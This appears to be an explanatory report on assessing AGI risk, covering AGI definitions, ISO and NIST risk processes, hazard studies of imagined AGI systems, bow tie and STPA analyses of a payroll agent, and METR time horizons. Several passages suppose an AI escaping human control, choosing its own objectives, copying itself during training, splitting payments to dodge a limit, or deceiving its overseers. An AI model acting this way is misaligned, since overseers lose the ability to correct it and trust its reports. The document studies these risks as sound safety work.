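# How Organisations Can Assess the Risks of Artificial General Intelligence Before It Arrives

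## What organisations are trying to anticipate, and how risk assessment works

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across many domains. Some companies are trying to build it, and far more organisations, including banks, hospitals, schools and ministries, would have to deal with its effects. In an AGI risk assessment, an organisation tries to work out in advance what harm such systems could cause, how likely and serious it would be, and which preparations to fund now. The method comes from ordinary risk management, which firms already apply to fires, fraud and computer failures. It only partly applies to AGI, because experts disagree about what would count as AGI and when it will arrive.

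The definition above follows *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for RAND, an American nonprofit research organisation. Language models drafted most of the text and the researchers directed, checked and revised it, so the review is useful for the distinctions it draws rather than for new data. It treats AGI as a family of related concepts and lists eight of them. Three approaches show how much these concepts differ.

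### What counts as AGI

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Autonomous" rules out a system that needs a person to steer every step, and "outperform" means that matching humans is not enough. The definition doesn't specify what share of work counts as "most". *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), an essay by the company's chief executive, keeps the mission of making AGI benefit everyone but doesn't define AGI.

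*Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, proposes a scale rather than a single threshold. It argues against defining AGI by economic value, because producing that value seems to require someone to deploy the system, and law or ethics may keep a capable system out of use. The scale rates what a system can do by its performance and generality. Performance runs from "Emerging" (about as good as an unskilled person) through "Competent" (at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults), "Expert" (90th) and "Virtuoso" (99th) to "Superhuman" (better than everyone). Generality is the range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills, on which the system reaches that level. On this scale, AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, was a narrow Superhuman system, and the ChatGPT of 2023 was general but only Emerging. OpenAI's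 threshold is at about Virtuoso, two levels above the Competent AGI that fits many other definitions.

Morris and colleagues treat autonomy separately from capability, because designers and users choose how much autonomy a system has. More capable models make higher levels of autonomy possible, but people can still choose lower ones.

| Autonomy level | Division of work | Example risks in *Levels of AGI* |
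|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | A person does everything | Those that exist already |
| 1. Tool | A person controls the task; AI automates minor parts | Loss of skill, disruption of established industries |
| 2. Consultant | AI does substantial work when a person asks | Over-trust, targeted manipulation |
| 3. Collaborator | Person and AI share goals and tasks as equals | Emotional attachment to AI, rapid social change |
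| 4. Expert | AI leads; a person guides it or does parts | Mass loss of jobs |
| 5. Agent | AI works alone | Misalignment (aims its makers did not intend), concentration of power |

The third approach comes from psychology. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition based on a century of test results, and adapts human tests to each. The abilities include general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, working memory and the long-term storage of new memories. Each counts for 10% of the total score, and 100% means AGI. GPT-4 scored 27%. GPT-5 scored 57%, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new memories. These scores date from October 2025, and newer models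 have since overtaken both systems, but the method still applies.

As *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out, this definition leaves open whether a system must act on its own or only answer prompts well. The charter puts the ability to act autonomously first. Hendrycks and colleagues also state that their score does not measure economically valuable specialised know-how or the likely pace of automation.

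Suppose a bureau runs the payroll for several hundred small firms. If it plans for AGI in the charter's sense, it must prepare for systems that replace its clerks and perhaps do much of its clients' work too, which could mean falling demand, redundancies and a different business. If it instead waits for a model to score 100% on the psychological tests, it may wait too long. A model with no lasting memory could score 90% at most, yet it might handle most payroll queries once ordinary software gave it the right records. If the bureau uses the DeepMind scale, it must also decide whether an AI system may release payments or only draft them for a clerk to approve.

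### Capability, deployment and transformation

Even when organisations agree on a definition of AGI, they still have to decide which date to plan for. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages. Capability is reached when any system can first do the task, probably inside the company that built it. Deployment comes when widely used products or workflows incorporate the capability. Transformation begins when its effects appear at scale in productivity, labour markets, national security or relations between states. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right.

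The gaps between stages have several causes. A developer may hold a finished system back for legal, regulatory or strategic reasons. Once it is on sale, buyers have to reorganise their work around it, which can be slow. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after the first use of electricity. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) adds that a general technology changes a society only if it also keeps improving, spreads through the economy and leads to complementary inventions.

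Electricity may be a poor guide to AI, though. Factories needed new wiring and new buildings, whereas a cloud service can reach its users at once. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. RAND's researchers also say capable AI might speed up its own deployment. Nobody knows how long the gaps will be, so planners have no firm basis for assuming decades.

Some harms can occur before the later stages. A model that can mount serious cyberattacks is dangerous as soon as someone who would misuse it has access, even if few firms have bought it. RAND therefore advises tying security measures to capability, and basing labour and education policy on measured economic effects, which leave more time to adjust.

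### What developers and adopters can see and control

A developer, meaning an organisation that builds the most capable general-purpose models, is closest to the first stage. It can test a model before outsiders use it and measure how much AI is speeding up the developer's own research. It also decides on training, safeguards and release. Sarma and colleagues expect outsiders' estimates of that speed-up, inferred from indirect signs, to be far less reliable.

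Adopters are organisations that use AI, or are affected by it, without building such models. A school whose pupils use chatbots at home is affected even if it has bought nothing. Adopters learn about a new capability from a supplier's announcement, an outside test or a competitor's prices. They can see their own work better than any developer can, including which tasks staff hand to AI, how often the results are wrong and what an hour's outage costs. When they use AI themselves, they choose the tasks, the level of autonomy, the permissions, the supplier and the fallback, but they have little say over when the next model appears.

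Even an adopter cannot fully predict how AI will perform in its own work. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) says that a generative AI system can be very good on average and still fail on particular tasks that its users cannot foresee, and that a small change of wording or format can reverse the result. The paper cites a field experiment in which AI improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that looked similar. A successful pilot on one task at the payroll bureau would therefore be only weak evidence of how the system would perform on a similar one.

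### The ordinary risk process

The 2018 edition of ISO 31000, the International Organization for Standardization's general standard for managing risk, defines risk management as "coordinated activities to direct and control an organisation with regard to risk". *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (Schuett, 2022) quotes that definition and describes two voluntary frameworks for AI that were then in draft. Both were published in 2023. One, ISO/IEC 23894, applies the ISO 31000 process to AI and adds guidance on sources of risk specific to AI.

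1. Scope. The organisation decides which activities and what period the assessment covers, and how much harm it will tolerate. The payroll bureau might take its monthly payment run over the next three years.
2. Identify. It lists hazards, which are sources of possible harm, before judging how likely or how bad they are. An AI agent could pay the wrong people, or the AI supplier could go offline on payday.
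3. Analyse. It estimates the likelihood and the consequences of each harm, and how well existing controls work.
4. Evaluate. It compares the results with the harm it has said it will tolerate, and decides what needs action.
5. Treat. It avoids the risk, reduces it, shares it through insurance or contracts, or accepts it knowingly.
6. Monitor. It checks whether the controls work and the estimates still hold, and reopens the assessment when they do not.

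Consultation and record-keeping continue throughout this process. Version 1.0 of the other framework, the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides similar work into four functions. Govern assigns responsibility, sets policy and supports the other three. Map establishes the context and identifies risks, Measure analyses and tracks them, and Manage sets priorities and acts on them. An organisation that already follows one of these frameworks does not need a separate process for AGI, but it needs to change how it carries out the analysis step.

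### Likelihood times severity, and where it fails

The usual analysis combines two quantities. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which guides the writers of safety standards, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, a definition that Faroldi (2024), in *A(G)I and Risk*, a talk on AGI and European law, takes as his target. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply:

expected loss = likelihood × severity

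Suppose the payroll bureau estimates that its AI agent has a 5% chance each year of making a serious payment error, which would cost £400,000. The expected loss is 5% of £400,000, or £20,000 a year. An outage on payday is more likely, at 40%, but would cost only £30,000, so its expected loss is £12,000 and the payment error takes priority. If a second approval step costs £8,000 a year and cuts the chance of error to 1%, the expected loss falls by £16,000 to £4,000, a net saving of £8,000. Expected loss doesn't show how severe a single loss could be, however. A 1% chance of losing £2 million also comes to £20,000, but that loss might close the business.

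The bureau could try the same calculation for "AGI makes our service unnecessary within three years". One manager might estimate a 5% probability and a £1 million loss, and another 60% and £10 million. The expected loss would then be anywhere from £50,000 to £6 million, a 120-fold range that could justify almost any budget or none.

More careful estimating would narrow that range only a little. An organisation could get the 5% for payment errors by counting past errors, but there is no record of past AGIs to count. The arrival of AGI is also poorly defined, and estimates depend heavily on how the question is worded. In one survey of AI researchers, two descriptions of human-level automation produced median dates 69 years apart.

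AI is also changing quickly. Four leading developers released major new models within 25 days in late 2025, and the annual *International AI Safety Report* needed two updates before its next edition. The hazard depends on the system around a model as well as the model itself. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) recommends testing whole systems, because instructions, tools and calls to other AI systems alter what a model can do. An organisation could therefore change its own hazard within hours by giving an older model access to its bank account.

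Severity is also hard to rate when an assessment covers society as well as the organisation. *Complex systems perspective in assessing risks in artificial intelligence* contrasts harm to one person's health, which may appear quite soon, with harm to democracy, which could build up over decades and affect millions of people. Rating both on a single scale would require a value judgement about how they compare, and the resulting score would hide that judgement.

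Analysts call this deep uncertainty, meaning that the parties cannot agree on the probabilities or on the model that would produce them. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about AGI. Multiplying likelihood by severity is still useful for the payment error and the outage. For AGI itself, it is better to ask which preparations would work across the whole range of conclusions, and what observation should prompt a change of plan.

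### Is AGI a threshold at all?

Some writers would drop the concept of AGI from risk assessment. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that AI abilities arrive unevenly, so there will be no clear moment when anyone has achieved AGI. An AI system could threaten national security yet not count as AGI because it lacks an unrelated ability, such as folding clothes. The paper proposes basing policy on three specific abilities instead: sophisticated cyberattack, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. *Defining dangerous AI* (2025) likewise argues that the usual concept of AGI may be a poor way to identify systems that endanger humanity.

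Unevenness can be measured, however, and Hendrycks and colleagues warn against concluding that intelligence is too uneven to understand systematically. They recommend publishing the whole profile, since a system could score 90% in total and still be unable to store any new long-term memories. Burnell and colleagues propose no total at all. For each of ten faculties, they would show where a system falls in the distribution of human scores, using a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. They add that an organisation must still test the system in the workflow where it means to use it.

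The objection seems right about triggers, the values fixed in advance at which a review or action begins. "When AGI arrives" is useless as a trigger, and a named ability or a measured error rate is better. The objection is less convincing about scope. A payroll bureau can't use a list of three dangerous abilities to anticipate what happens when AI becomes competent at most office work at once, and its displaced clerks find that other employers have automated the same jobs. The breadth of AI's abilities matters in that case, and AGI is a useful name for it even without a precise boundary.

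### Does the notion of risk apply?

Faroldi argues that risk management in European AI law treats AI as a product with an intended purpose, whereas AGI would be an agent that might find new means to an end, adopt unexpected intermediate goals, or even change the end. In his view, this makes nearly every step of risk management fail. Nobody can identify the risks of a system whose form and abilities are unknown. The probabilities are hard to estimate, and no familiar scale fits the severity of an existential catastrophe. Controls may fail because a misaligned AGI might take control itself, and nobody could responsibly deploy such a system to test it. The only treatment left would be extreme precaution, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

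This objection is hard to answer if the assessment is purely numerical, but it is weaker against the whole process. ISO 31000 defines risk more broadly than Guide 51, as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. Those objectives belong to the organisation, so the definition works even if the AI has no intended purpose. People also still make many of the choices. Morris and colleagues note that a developer could build an AGI and decide not to run it autonomously, and could first test dangerous abilities in an isolated setting. RAND's researchers point to defence planners, who prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability.

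Faroldi argues that one step, evaluation, is still possible, because existential risks should never be acceptable. A developer can write that into its criteria as a limit that no expected benefit may offset, and multiply likelihood by severity only for losses it could survive. The limit is less useful to an adopter, which cannot stop another company from building the system. But it can still refuse to give an AI agent powers the adopter cannot take back.

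## Analysing the hazards of systems that do not yet exist

Engineers often look for hazards in systems that nobody has built yet, working from drawings. In some methods, of which failure mode and effects analysis is the best known, they take each component in turn and work out what would happen if it failed. In others, they start with an accident and work backwards to its possible causes. Both approaches require a description of the system, and nobody has one for AGI. Faroldi concluded that nobody can identify AGI's risks, but a group of safety researchers, mostly at Australian universities, has tried to do so.

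### What researchers had found by 2020

McLean, Read and colleagues began by reviewing earlier work. For *The risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence* (2021), they searched three databases in August 2020 for peer-reviewed journal articles on the risks of AI at or above human level. The search returned 136 records. After removing duplicates, applying their selection criteria and following up reference lists, they had 16 articles.

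Eight of the 16 were philosophical discussions based on existing theories and concepts. Five used models, such as a fault tree (a diagram of the events that could combine to cause an accident) or a model of developers racing each other. Two examined whether existing standards and laws would be adequate for AGI, and one surveyed public opinion.

The reviewers sorted the risks into six categories:

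- an AGI removing itself from human control
- unsafe goals, whether people set them or the AGI develops them
- unsafe development, especially in a race to be first
- poor ethics, morals and values in the AGI
- inadequate management by existing legal and risk processes
- existential risks to humanity as a whole

These categories mix causes, mechanisms and outcomes, so a single scenario can fall under several of them. For example, a race between developers could produce an AGI with unsafe goals, which could escape control and threaten humanity. This scenario falls under four of the six categories. The list is a reasonable way to check that an assessment has not left out a whole type of risk, but it can't be used to decide which risk to work on first.

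The review found few articles partly because it excluded conference papers, preprints and books, and computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences. Its more useful finding is that only three of the 16 articles described what the AGI would do. Most formal methods of risk assessment require at least a description of the system's tasks and goals, so there was little to analyse in the other 13. None of the articles dealt with defence or health care, although an earlier survey had found military connections in nine of 45 AGI projects.

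### Breaking an imaginary aircraft

The group wrote the missing description itself. Safety researchers call this an "envisioned world", an account of a future system and its people, equipment and goals that analysts can treat as a design. In *When tomorrow comes*, Salmon, McLean and colleagues (2024) imagined an uncrewed combat aircraft system run by an AGI and applied two methods to it, "broken nodes" and "broken links".

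The first method uses a chart called an abstraction hierarchy. The purposes of the system are at the top, followed by the measures of success, the general functions, what the equipment can do, and the physical objects. Each item, or node, is a means to the items linked above it. To break a node, the analyst assumes that it fails or is missing, and follows the links to see what else fails with it.

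An earlier study of railway level crossings by some of the same researchers gives a concrete example. In *Pathways to Failure?*, Salmon, Lenne and colleagues examined the function of alerting road users to a train, which depends on lights, bells and gates. If a crossing has no gates and a driver misses the lights and bells, that function fails, and road and rail traffic are no longer kept apart. They traced this pathway in the Kerang crash of 2007, in which a lorry and a passenger train collided and 11 passengers died. They already knew about Kerang when they built the chart, so the match illustrates the method but does not show that it can predict accidents. They recommended testing the method's predictions against real events.

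The analysis of the aircraft produced five categories of risk: sub-optimal performance, goal alignment, super-intelligence, over-control and enfeeblement (which usually means people losing the ability to manage without AI). Salmon and colleagues think existing defence design processes could handle most of the performance risks, but they say conventional safety management has never had to deal with goal alignment or super-intelligence.

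Two earlier reports on the same imagined aircraft reached a similar view. *It's risk, Jim, but not as we know it* (Salmon, McLean and colleagues, 2022) used broken nodes alone, and *Summoning the demon?* (Read, Salmon and colleagues, 2023) used three methods. Both concluded that the most critical risks arise when the AGI pursues its goals at the expense of other things the system should protect, or becomes too intelligent for people to manage, rather than when it performs poorly.

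That conclusion matters for method, because a search for broken parts would miss the hazards of an aircraft that works too well, but it is weaker as evidence about AGI. The three reports share most of their authors and describe one aircraft, so they don't confirm each other independently. The two new categories also closely resemble "unsafe goals" and "removal from human control" in the 2021 review, which many of the same people wrote. It is therefore unclear whether the method led them to these categories or they already had them in mind.

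The same doubt applies to the remedies proposed in the 2024 aircraft study, which are controls on developers, controls inside the AGI and controls in the wider system around it. *Managing the risks posed by Artificial General Intelligence*, a University of the Sunshine Coast project page, lists the same three kinds, with examples such as built-in decision rules and outside regulation. The newest publication on that page dates from 2020, so these categories probably guided the study as much as they resulted from it.

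### The road system and its 363 risks

*Forecasting emergent risks in advanced AI systems* (McLean, King and colleagues, 2023) describes the group's other, more detailed envisioned world, in which a government-owned AGI called MILTON manages the roads of one Australian state in about 2050. MILTON directs autonomous vehicles, signs and cameras, and has a team of human controllers. Ordinary drivers also use the roads. Its stated goals are safety, efficiency, a better environment and sound finances.

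The researchers invented MILTON in three online workshops. Six of them then spent two days drawing three networks. The first shows five main tasks and their 37 sub-tasks, the second shows 33 actors, such as drivers, police and insurers, and the third shows 41 pieces of information. A link between two tasks or two actors means information has to pass between them.

To break a link, the analyst assumes that one named piece of information does not get through and writes down what would happen. If MILTON doesn't send crash data to vehicle manufacturers, they can't use it to design safer cars. If MILTON's objectives don't pass from the people managing it to its operations, it may choose its own. One analyst worked through all the links, a second reviewed the results, and the rest of the team then revised and agreed on them. They identified 141 risks from the task network and 222 from the social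 network.

| Category | Task links | Social links | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 65 | 118 | 183 |
| Efficiency | 51 | 81 | 132 |
| Public relations | 38 | 35 | 73 |
| Design | – | 26 | 26 |
| Environment | 7 | 14 | 21 |
| Removal from human control | 11 | 10 | 21 |
| Economic performance | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Compliance | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| Self-preservation | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The totals exceed 363 because one risk can belong to several categories. The researchers also coded whether each risk would hold back improvements to MILTON, to the roads or to both. Those counts come to 362, so this code barely distinguishes the risks.

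The figure of 363 counts the ways in which information could fail to arrive, and it depends on how finely the team divided the information. Splitting "traffic status" into three items would have raised the total without any change on the roads. The team also did not rate how likely or serious each risk was, so the 21 entries for loss of human control, about 6% of the total, do not measure its share of the danger.

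Some risks fall outside the method. It deals with missing information, so it would not pick up a forged traffic report. The social network includes only links to and from MILTON, so it leaves out anything that arises between, for example, a cyclist and an autonomous car. The team also excluded cyberattacks. Some of the team's most striking ideas, such as MILTON using social media to push human drivers off the roads, came from the shape of the network and existing theory about AGI, not from broken links.

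Still, some of the output would be hard to get from general argument. Someone thinking about AGI in the abstract would probably not have started with public relations, yet it turned out to be closely connected to everything else, and 73 risks could damage it. The researchers point out that the public might reject the system if it doesn't explain how it is performing.

McLean and colleagues acknowledge that nobody outside the team validated the networks or the list of risks. They argue that there are no experts to ask, because nobody is building an AGI to run a road system. That is a fair reason for not checking whether the list is correct, but it doesn't explain why nobody checked whether another team would produce the same list. Two teams could analyse the same description separately and compare results. A team could also apply the method to an older system, using only what people knew at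 the time, and compare the results with what later went wrong. Until someone does this, an organisation can use such a list to prompt its own thinking, but shouldn't treat it as a finding.

### Ten techniques from other industries

An organisation with a real system to examine can use more established tools. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) reviewed more than 100 techniques from an international standard and from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, and selected ten that developers could borrow. They dropped techniques that cover only business risks or neglect rare extreme events, and most of those that deal with routine human error or hardware failure.

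| Step | Technique | What a team does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify | Scenario analysis | Describes possible futures and looks for risks in each | Little guidance on which trends to combine |
| Identify | Fishbone method | Starts from an unwanted event and keeps asking why | Misses feedback loops |
| Identify | Typologies and taxonomies | Sorts known risks to expose gaps | A single scheme may miss important risks |
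| Analyse | Causal mapping | Draws arrows between events, including loops | Usually gives no likelihoods |
| Analyse | Delphi technique | Collects experts' estimates over several anonymous rounds | Weak on unprecedented events |
| Analyse | Cross-impact analysis | Asks how each event would change the odds of the others | Slow, and may neglect extremes |
| Analyse | Bow tie analysis | Maps causes, consequences and controls around one event | Assumes a straight causal chain |
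| Analyse | System-theoretic process analysis | Looks for ways in which controls could be unsafe | Complex and slow to learn |
| Evaluate | Checklists | Asks fixed questions at fixed moments | Miss what nobody has thought of |
| Evaluate | Risk matrices | Places risks on a grid of likelihood and consequence | Catastrophic risks are hard to place |

Koessler and Schuett chose the ten techniques by argument and by looking at practice in other industries, but did not try them out at an AI developer. They say the techniques will not be enough for catastrophic risks, and that developers also need to test directly for dangerous capabilities.

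### A bow tie for a payments agent

Suppose the payroll bureau from the previous section lets an AI agent approve payments. A bow tie diagram puts one unwanted event in the middle, in this case "the agent approves a wrong payment", with its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. The team then writes a preventive control between each cause and the event, and a reactive control between the event and each consequence.

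| Side | What could happen | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | A forged email changes the account for a client's pension contributions | A clerk phones the pension provider on a number already on file |
| Cause | A client's payroll file has a misplaced decimal point | The bank rejects any payment above a fixed limit |
| Cause | The agent splits a large payment to stay under the limit | The bank also caps each payee's daily total |
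| Consequence | Money reaches a fraudster | The bureau asks the bank to recall it |
| Consequence | A client's employees go unpaid | A reserve fund covers emergency advances |
| Consequence | The agent repeats the error for other clients | A manager cuts off the agent's access to the bank |

Fuller versions of the diagram also show what could defeat a control. For example, the clerk may be too busy to phone on payday, so the software should hold any change of account until someone has logged the call. A developer could draw the same kind of diagram for a model copying itself during training, with barriers to outside hardware on the left and automatic detection of copies on the right.

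The bow tie is quick to draw and soon shows where a control is missing. Koessler and Schuett warn that some diagrams need careful protection because an attacker could use them as a guide. They also say that the method often only records what people already know, and that it ignores interactions between causes. *Applying the “SOTEC” framework of sociotechnical risk analysis*, which studies a robot swarm for a public cloakroom, makes the related criticism that earlier analyses of swarms tended to trace an accident to a failure in one robot or group of robots, and neglected human, organisational and social factors.

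### When every part works as specified

Analysts use system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to look for accidents that can happen even when no part has failed. An STPA of the same payments agent would go as follows.

1. Define the system and the losses. The system includes only what the bureau can at least partly control: the agent, the payroll software, the connection to the bank, the clerk and the manager. The losses are money paid to the wrong person, money paid twice and employees left unpaid.
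2. State the hazards and constraints. In STPA a hazard is a state of the system that could lead to a loss, such as "the agent can release money while its records disagree with the bank's". The constraint is the reverse: no release while the records disagree.
3. Draw the control structure. The manager sets the agent's limits and can suspend it. The agent approves, holds or rejects payments. Its commands go out through the bank connection, and feedback comes back as confirmations and a nightly report.
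4. Look for unsafe control actions, of which there are four types.
5. Work out what could cause each one, and add constraints to prevent it.

| How a control action can be unsafe | Example at the bureau |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes it | The manager does not suspend the agent after a duplicate payment |
| The context is wrong | The agent approves a payment while a change of account awaits a check |
| It comes too early or too late | The agent approves the payroll after the bank's cut-off time |
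| It lasts too long or stops too soon | The agent keeps resubmitting a payment that the bank has already made |

In the last example, the bank might be busy on payday and take 90 seconds to confirm payments, which its contract allows. The agent has instructions to resubmit any payment that is still unconfirmed after 60 seconds, so the bank receives two valid requests and pays both. The nightly report lists the duplicates correctly, but by then the money has gone. The bank, the agent and the report have all worked as specified, but the agent acted on a false assumption about what the bank had done. A review of each part on its own would probably miss this. An easy remedy is to give every payment a unique reference so that the bank rejects a repeat.

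Koessler and Schuett describe a similar case in aviation. While a plane's anti-skid system is operating, the wheel-speed signals can briefly drop to zero, and both automatic brake controllers may then misjudge what the wheels are doing.

Koessler and Schuett also sketch an STPA for a developer that is about to train a very capable model. The loss is the model escaping human control. Engineers and automatic mechanisms are the controllers, shutdown is one of the control actions, and tests during training provide feedback. Control could fail if the model deceives or manipulates the people in charge. This makes the problem much harder, because the feedback then depends on the system the engineers want to control. STPA can reveal that dependence, but it can't provide a trustworthy test. Koessler and Schuett say that STPA is probably more useful for controlling AI systems than for giving them the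 right aims.

The inventors of STPA say it finds more causes of accidents than other techniques. Others think it finds different causes, which would be a reason to use it alongside those techniques. Safety researchers have begun applying it to loss of control over AI, including cases where people lose influence gradually. Koessler and Schuett advise starting with a bow tie and keeping STPA for the parts that turn out to be complicated, which seems sensible for most organisations.

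### From hazard to pathway to estimated harm

These diagrams do not show how much harm a hazard would do. Nuclear and aerospace engineers estimate this with probabilistic risk assessment, which *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) adapts for AI systems. Assessors first consider aspects of a system, such as its capabilities, its knowledge and what its surroundings allow it to do, and list the hazards each could create. They then trace pathways from those aspects to harm in the world, working both forward from the aspects and backward from the harm. They estimate a likelihood band and a severity band for each pathway, record their evidence and assumptions, and combine the results in a report card.

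The payroll bureau could quantify one pathway in its bow-tie diagram, the forged change of account. Suppose it receives 24 such emails a year. The agent accepts 5% of them, the clerk's phone call fails to catch 10% of those, the bank fails to recall the money half the time, and each loss is £50,000.

expected annual loss = 24 × 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.50 × £50,000 = £3,000

A single figure does not show how uncertain the inputs are. If the agent's error rate could be from 1% to 20%, the clerk's from 5% to 30%, and the chance of a failed recall from 30% to 80%, the answer ranges from £180 to £57,600. This 320-fold range is wider than the 120-fold range that the two managers produced for AGI in the previous section, but the bureau can narrow this one. Most of the spread comes from the agent's error rate, which the bureau can measure by sending the agent 500 forged emails in a test. If the agent accepts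 15, its error rate is probably between 2% and 5%, and the range shrinks to £360 to £14,400.

The calculation also assumes that the phone call works equally well on every forgery. A forgery good enough to fool the agent may well fool the clerk too. If the clerk misses 40% of the forgeries that get past the agent, the expected loss rises from £3,000 to £12,000. The problem gets worse with a more capable AI, because an agent whose goal was to get a payment through might help persuade the clerk. Multiplying separate probabilities would then badly understate the risk.

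Koessler and Schuett object to using fault trees and event trees for catastrophic risks in general, arguing that they reduce interacting technical, economic and political factors to a sequence of yes-or-no events. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which also tries to map pathways from hazard to catastrophe, cites a distinction between decisive and accumulative existential risks. A chain of probabilities suits a decisive event, such as a cyberattack that disables a power grid. It works poorly for a slow loss of human influence, an accumulative harm with no single last step whose probability anyone could estimate.

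### Do risk matrices help?

Many organisations use a risk matrix instead of doing the arithmetic. They score each risk for likelihood and consequence, often from 1 to 5, and read its priority off a grid. Suppose the payroll bureau uses three levels for each and multiplies the scores.

| Score | Likelihood in a year | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 10% | Below £20,000 |
| 2 | 10% to 50% | £20,000 to £200,000 |
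| 3 | Above 50% | Above £200,000 |

Each cell covers a wide range of risks. An 11% chance of losing £21,000 and a 49% chance of losing £199,000 both score 2 × 2 = 4, although the second risk's expected loss is 42 times as large.

The matrix can also rank two risks in the wrong order. A 12% chance of losing £25,000 scores 4, with an expected loss of £3,000. A 9% chance of losing £2 million scores 3 (1 × 3), with an expected loss of £180,000. The bureau would deal first with the risk whose expected loss is 60 times smaller, and postpone the one that could close it. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), by the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox, describes both faults and finds that a matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random when likely risks tend to be mild and unlikely ones severe. AI risks may well have that pattern, with frequent small errors and a remote chance of disaster.

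Koessler and Schuett strongly recommend risk matrices because they let an organisation compare different kinds of risk and decide which to treat first. For catastrophic risks, they suggest that a developer add a "global" level at the top of the consequence scale and give consequence more weight than likelihood. The developer can also replace likelihood with vulnerability, which is how badly exposed the organisation would be given its existing controls. Vulnerability is often easier to judge for an event that has never happened, and a bow tie analysis or an STPA supplies much of the evidence.

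These changes would correct the reversed ranking above if the bureau gave top priority to anything that might cost more than £200,000. The cells would still be too coarse, since £200,000 and £20 million would share a level. But a small firm with 40 hazards can't work through a pathway calculation for each, and it can sort them on a matrix in a morning, as long as it uses the result only to decide what to analyse next. Any hazard that could close the business or that sits close to a boundary between cells should get a proper analysis, whichever cell it is in.

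## Tests and trends that track what AI systems can do

The payroll bureau can measure how often its current agent accepts a forged email, but that figure will go out of date when the supplier changes the model. To plan further ahead, an organisation needs indicators, quantities it tracks over time because a change in them could affect a decision. The best-known indicator of AI capability is the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes estimates of it.

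### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, set out the method.

1. Collect tasks. They used 170, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In one of the shortest, the agent picks out a script from four file names, which takes a person about three seconds. In one of the longer ones, it speeds up a program for testing share trades, which takes about eight hours. A computer can score every task.
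2. Time people. Professionals with about five years' experience made more than 800 attempts, lasting 2,529 hours in all. The length of a task is the average (geometric mean) of the successful times. For 21 tasks without such times, the researchers estimated a length.
3. Run the AI. An agent attempts each task about eight times, and the researchers count each attempt as a success or a failure.
4. Fit a curve of success against task length:

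chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve passes through 80%. Kwa and colleagues found that it was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published METR's latest update on 20 November. Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, as Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports from an article in The Information. If that means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, and the 80% horizon is a fifth as long, the curve gives these chances of success:

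| Length of task for a person | Chance that the AI succeeds |
|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 99% |
| 2 hours | 93% |
| 8 hours | 80% |
| 40 hours | 50% |
| 167 hours (a working month) | 23% |

The payroll bureau would want a success rate of at least 99%, but the top row is the least trustworthy. METR's page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives no 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks. The estimate also depends on the curve used. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) raises the possibility that success rates fall exponentially as tasks get longer. Under that curve, a 40-hour half-life would put the 99% point at 35 minutes instead of 12.

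People often misread the 50% figure in two other ways. The time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the agent works, and agents usually finish several times faster than a person would. The 50% success rate is also an average across tasks, so the chance of success on a given task can be much higher or lower. When METR tested GPT-5 on tasks close to its horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Rerunning a failed task may therefore not help.

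### From a horizon to a date

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds, and o3, released in 2025, had one of 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues calculated that the horizon had doubled every 207 days. With a larger set of tasks in January 2026, METR (2026) found a doubling time of 196.5 days over the whole period and 130.8 days since 2023. Faisal gives the latest figure as about 3.6 months. If the trend continues, an organisation can estimate when the horizon will reach a length that matters to it:

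T = D × log2(H1/H0)

T is the waiting time, D the doubling time, H0 the present horizon and H1 the horizon of concern. The logarithm is the number of doublings needed to get from H0 to H1.

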